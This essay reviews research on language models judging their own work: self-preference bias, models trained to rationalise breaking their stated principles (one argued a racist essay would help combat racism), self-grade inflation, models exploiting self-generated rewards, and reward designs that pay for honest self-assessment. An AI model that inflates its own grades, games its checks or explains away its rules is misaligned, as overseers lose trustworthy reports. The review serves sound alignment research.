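A model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) finds that stronger models favour their own answers more, but that much of this preference is for answers that really are better. The preference is suspicious when the model's own answer was worse. Even then, the model may not be biased, because a model that got a question wrong is probably also bad at judging other answers to it.

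In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated a judge model's bias towards its own answers from poor judgment. They took cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, replaced it with another model's losing answer to the same question, and asked the judge to compare again. They counted as favouritism only the extra votes the judge gave its own answer compared with the replacement. Across 37,448 comparisons, 10.4% of the apparent self-preference remained after this correction.

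Some models did have a real bias. On a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers about 65% of the time, 23 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. That result comes from only 58 questions. Two GPT models had the opposite tendency when judging news summaries. They voted for other models' inferior summaries about 20 percentage points more often than for their own inferior ones.

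A model can favour its own work without recognising it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) found in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* that models rated text they found predictable more highly than people did, whether or not the models had written it. A model's own text is usually predictable to it, so hiding the author's name would not remove this advantage.

The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before a verdict makes a model judge itself more fairly. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that a judge was less likely to favour its own worse answers when it wrote out its reasoning first. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit with their stricter comparison, and Qwen models seemed to favour themselves more when they reasoned first. In Valdesolo and DeSteno's experiment, people who had taken the better task also judged themselves more leniently when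 they were free to think.

None of these judges gained anything by choosing its own output, so the studies measure models' preference for their own work. They don't test what a judge would do if its reward depended on the verdict.

### Learning to explain away a rule

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, studied models that wrote out their reasons for breaking a rule. They first trained Llama 3 8B to have a tendency, such as preferring a small payoff now to a larger one later. They rewarded the model for its answer and format, but not for the quality of its reasoning. They then gave it a "constitution" that asked for the opposite tendency. This was a list of principles in the prompt, not a long published document like Anthropic's.

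The experiments covered five settings. In four of them, the researchers trained models to prefer an immediate or a delayed payoff, or a safe or a risky option. In the fifth, they trained a model to comply with harmful requests and then gave it principles about avoiding harm.

As training continued, the models followed the principles less, but still tried to justify their answers under them. One model's principles required the greatest long-term benefit, but it recommended the immediate payoff. It interpreted a principle about being helpful as support for this choice, and played down a principle about creating value by saying, "I may not even need it in a year". Another model argued that writing a racist essay would be good for society because it would make people angry, raise awareness, and so help to combat racism. Models trained to be cautious or to take risks defended that behaviour even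 under principles that favoured the opposite.

Howe and Carroll take the term "motivated reasoning" from Kunda and distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning. Reasoning is unfaithful if the reasons a model writes down are not the ones that led to its answer, and motivated if it slants towards a conclusion settled in advance. Motivated reasoning can still be faithful, since a model may accurately describe its own slanted thinking, as Anna would if she sincerely told someone about the unpaid dinner.

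The researchers measured the slant by having a larger model rate the reasoning from 1 to 5. As a check, one of them rated 50 examples, and the two ratings were identical for 27 and within a point of each other for 46.

The main experiment made excuses rather likely. Outside the harmful-request setting, the prompt told the model to give the answer it thought was right before going through the principles, so it had already taken a side. The models complied more when the prompt simply told them to follow the principles, but in most settings they still complied less as training went on. Howe and Carroll used one small model and ran each experiment once. They acknowledge that a leading company would be unlikely to train a model entirely on data that conflicted with its rules.

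Some of the people who faced Batson's mirror also came up with a convenient standard. The prompt was rather like the mirror because it made the models discuss each principle. But an excuse makes people feel better about what they did, and nothing suggests that the models needed to feel better. They had learned to give one kind of answer, and had presumably learned from human writing how people defend such answers.

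### Paying for honest self-assessment

The simplest countermeasure is to ignore the self-grade when calculating the reward. Africa and Ting did this in the honest condition, which reduced inflation on summaries and largely removed it on the clearer tasks. They warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation, because such a model might still give itself high grades to influence whether its developers release it.

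Another approach is to stop the judge from changing along with the model. Shafayat and colleagues took majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed throughout training, which prevented the collapse and gave about the same performance. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also attributes collapse to rewards that come from the model in training, and finds that separating the rewards from that model makes training more stable. But the model may learn less from fixed answers. Wilson and colleagues found that votes from the original model were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the change that true answers would have produced.

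Shafayat and colleagues also avoided the worst of the collapse by keeping the true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 174, and stopping training when accuracy on those began to fall. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also worked, and let the model keep improving for longer.

None of this gives a model a reason to assess itself accurately. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, added one. They had noticed that a model asked to write a proof and evaluate it in one go tended to declare the proof correct, even when a separate verifier could easily find flaws. The verifier is a language model trained to score proofs. It gives 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with small errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The model that writes the proof must also score it and describe any faults. Its reward is

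*R* = *F* × [0.76*s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *M*],

where *s* is the verifier's score, *s*′ is the writer's own score, *M* is a rating of how well the writer described the faults, and *F* checks the format. If the format is right and the description gets full marks, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score | Writer claims 0 | Writer claims 0.5 | Writer claims 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
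| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

Whatever the quality of the proof, the writer gets the highest reward when its own grade for the proof agrees with the verifier's. If the proof is hopeless, the writer gets 0.24 for saying so and nothing for giving it full marks. In the selfgrade condition of Africa and Ting, giving itself full marks would have earned the writer 1 every time.

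However, the formula doesn't reward a writer for expressing doubt. Suppose the writer thinks a proof has a 60% chance of deserving 1 and a 40% chance of deserving 0. The expected value of 1 − |*s*′ − *s*| is 0.6 if it claims 1, 0.5 if it claims 0.5, and 0.4 if it claims 0. It should therefore claim 1, although it is far from sure that the proof is perfect.

The factor *M* is needed because a verifier trained only to give the right scores could earn full marks while inventing the faults it cites. Mathematicians therefore also graded the verifier's explanations, and the researchers used those grades to train a model that checks whether the faults are real. That model's average rating of the explanations rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

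Self-assessment became useful after this training. The writer made 32 separate attempts at each problem from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist, and the proofs it rated highest were considerably better than its average proof. With much more computing time, the system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it failed to solve a problem, it could usually identify what was wrong with its proof. These results depend on the whole system, so they don't show how much the reward for honesty contributed.

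The verifier is also less independent than it sounds, because the writer starts its training as a copy of it. Both models originally relied on a set of proofs scored by mathematicians as their standard of correctness. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians' scores entirely, though checks found that the labels agreed well with expert opinion.

### What moral questions may lack

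Mathematics suits these methods because a proof is often easier to check than to find, and experts usually agree on whether a step is valid. He and colleagues tested a simpler case, in which a model had to combine some numbers to reach a target and then check its own result, which anyone can do with arithmetic. After about 200 steps the model began to exploit its own checking, but it recovered and kept improving.

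If a model's own verdict does not serve as its reward, something else must, and it is harder to say what that would be for moral questions. A fixed judge must have good judgment from the beginning, early stopping requires at least some questions with known answers, and the method of Shao and colleagues requires experts who agree with one another.

Some moral questions meet these conditions. Almost everyone would say that Anna should return the forty pounds, and developers could collect thousands of equally clear cases. But a model might learn to assess itself honestly on clear cases and still overrate itself on unclear ones, where nobody could easily correct it. One reason to worry about this is that summarization, the vaguest task in Africa and Ting's experiment, had the most grade inflation even when the grades earned no reward.

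For open-ended work, researchers often use a second model as an outside check. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), one model judges answers during training, and a stronger model from a different family judges them again every 20 steps. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the second's do not, the model in training has probably learned to exploit the first judge. A constant bias in either judge cannot produce or hide this widening gap, so the method can detect such exploitation but not a prejudice that both judges have shared all along. The researchers acknowledge that their stronger judge "is not ground truth". Agreement within a single model is even weaker evidence. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, says that consensus does not independently guarantee correctness.

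Moral judgments also depend on facts, though, and developers can check many of those. If a model reports that it tested some code, left a file alone, or warned the user about a problem, developers can use logs to see whether it did. They could reward accurate reports without settling any ethical question. That would give the inner judge more accurate facts but wouldn't improve how it judges them, since a model could describe exactly what it had done and still find a principle that seemed to permit it, as Howe and Carroll's models did.
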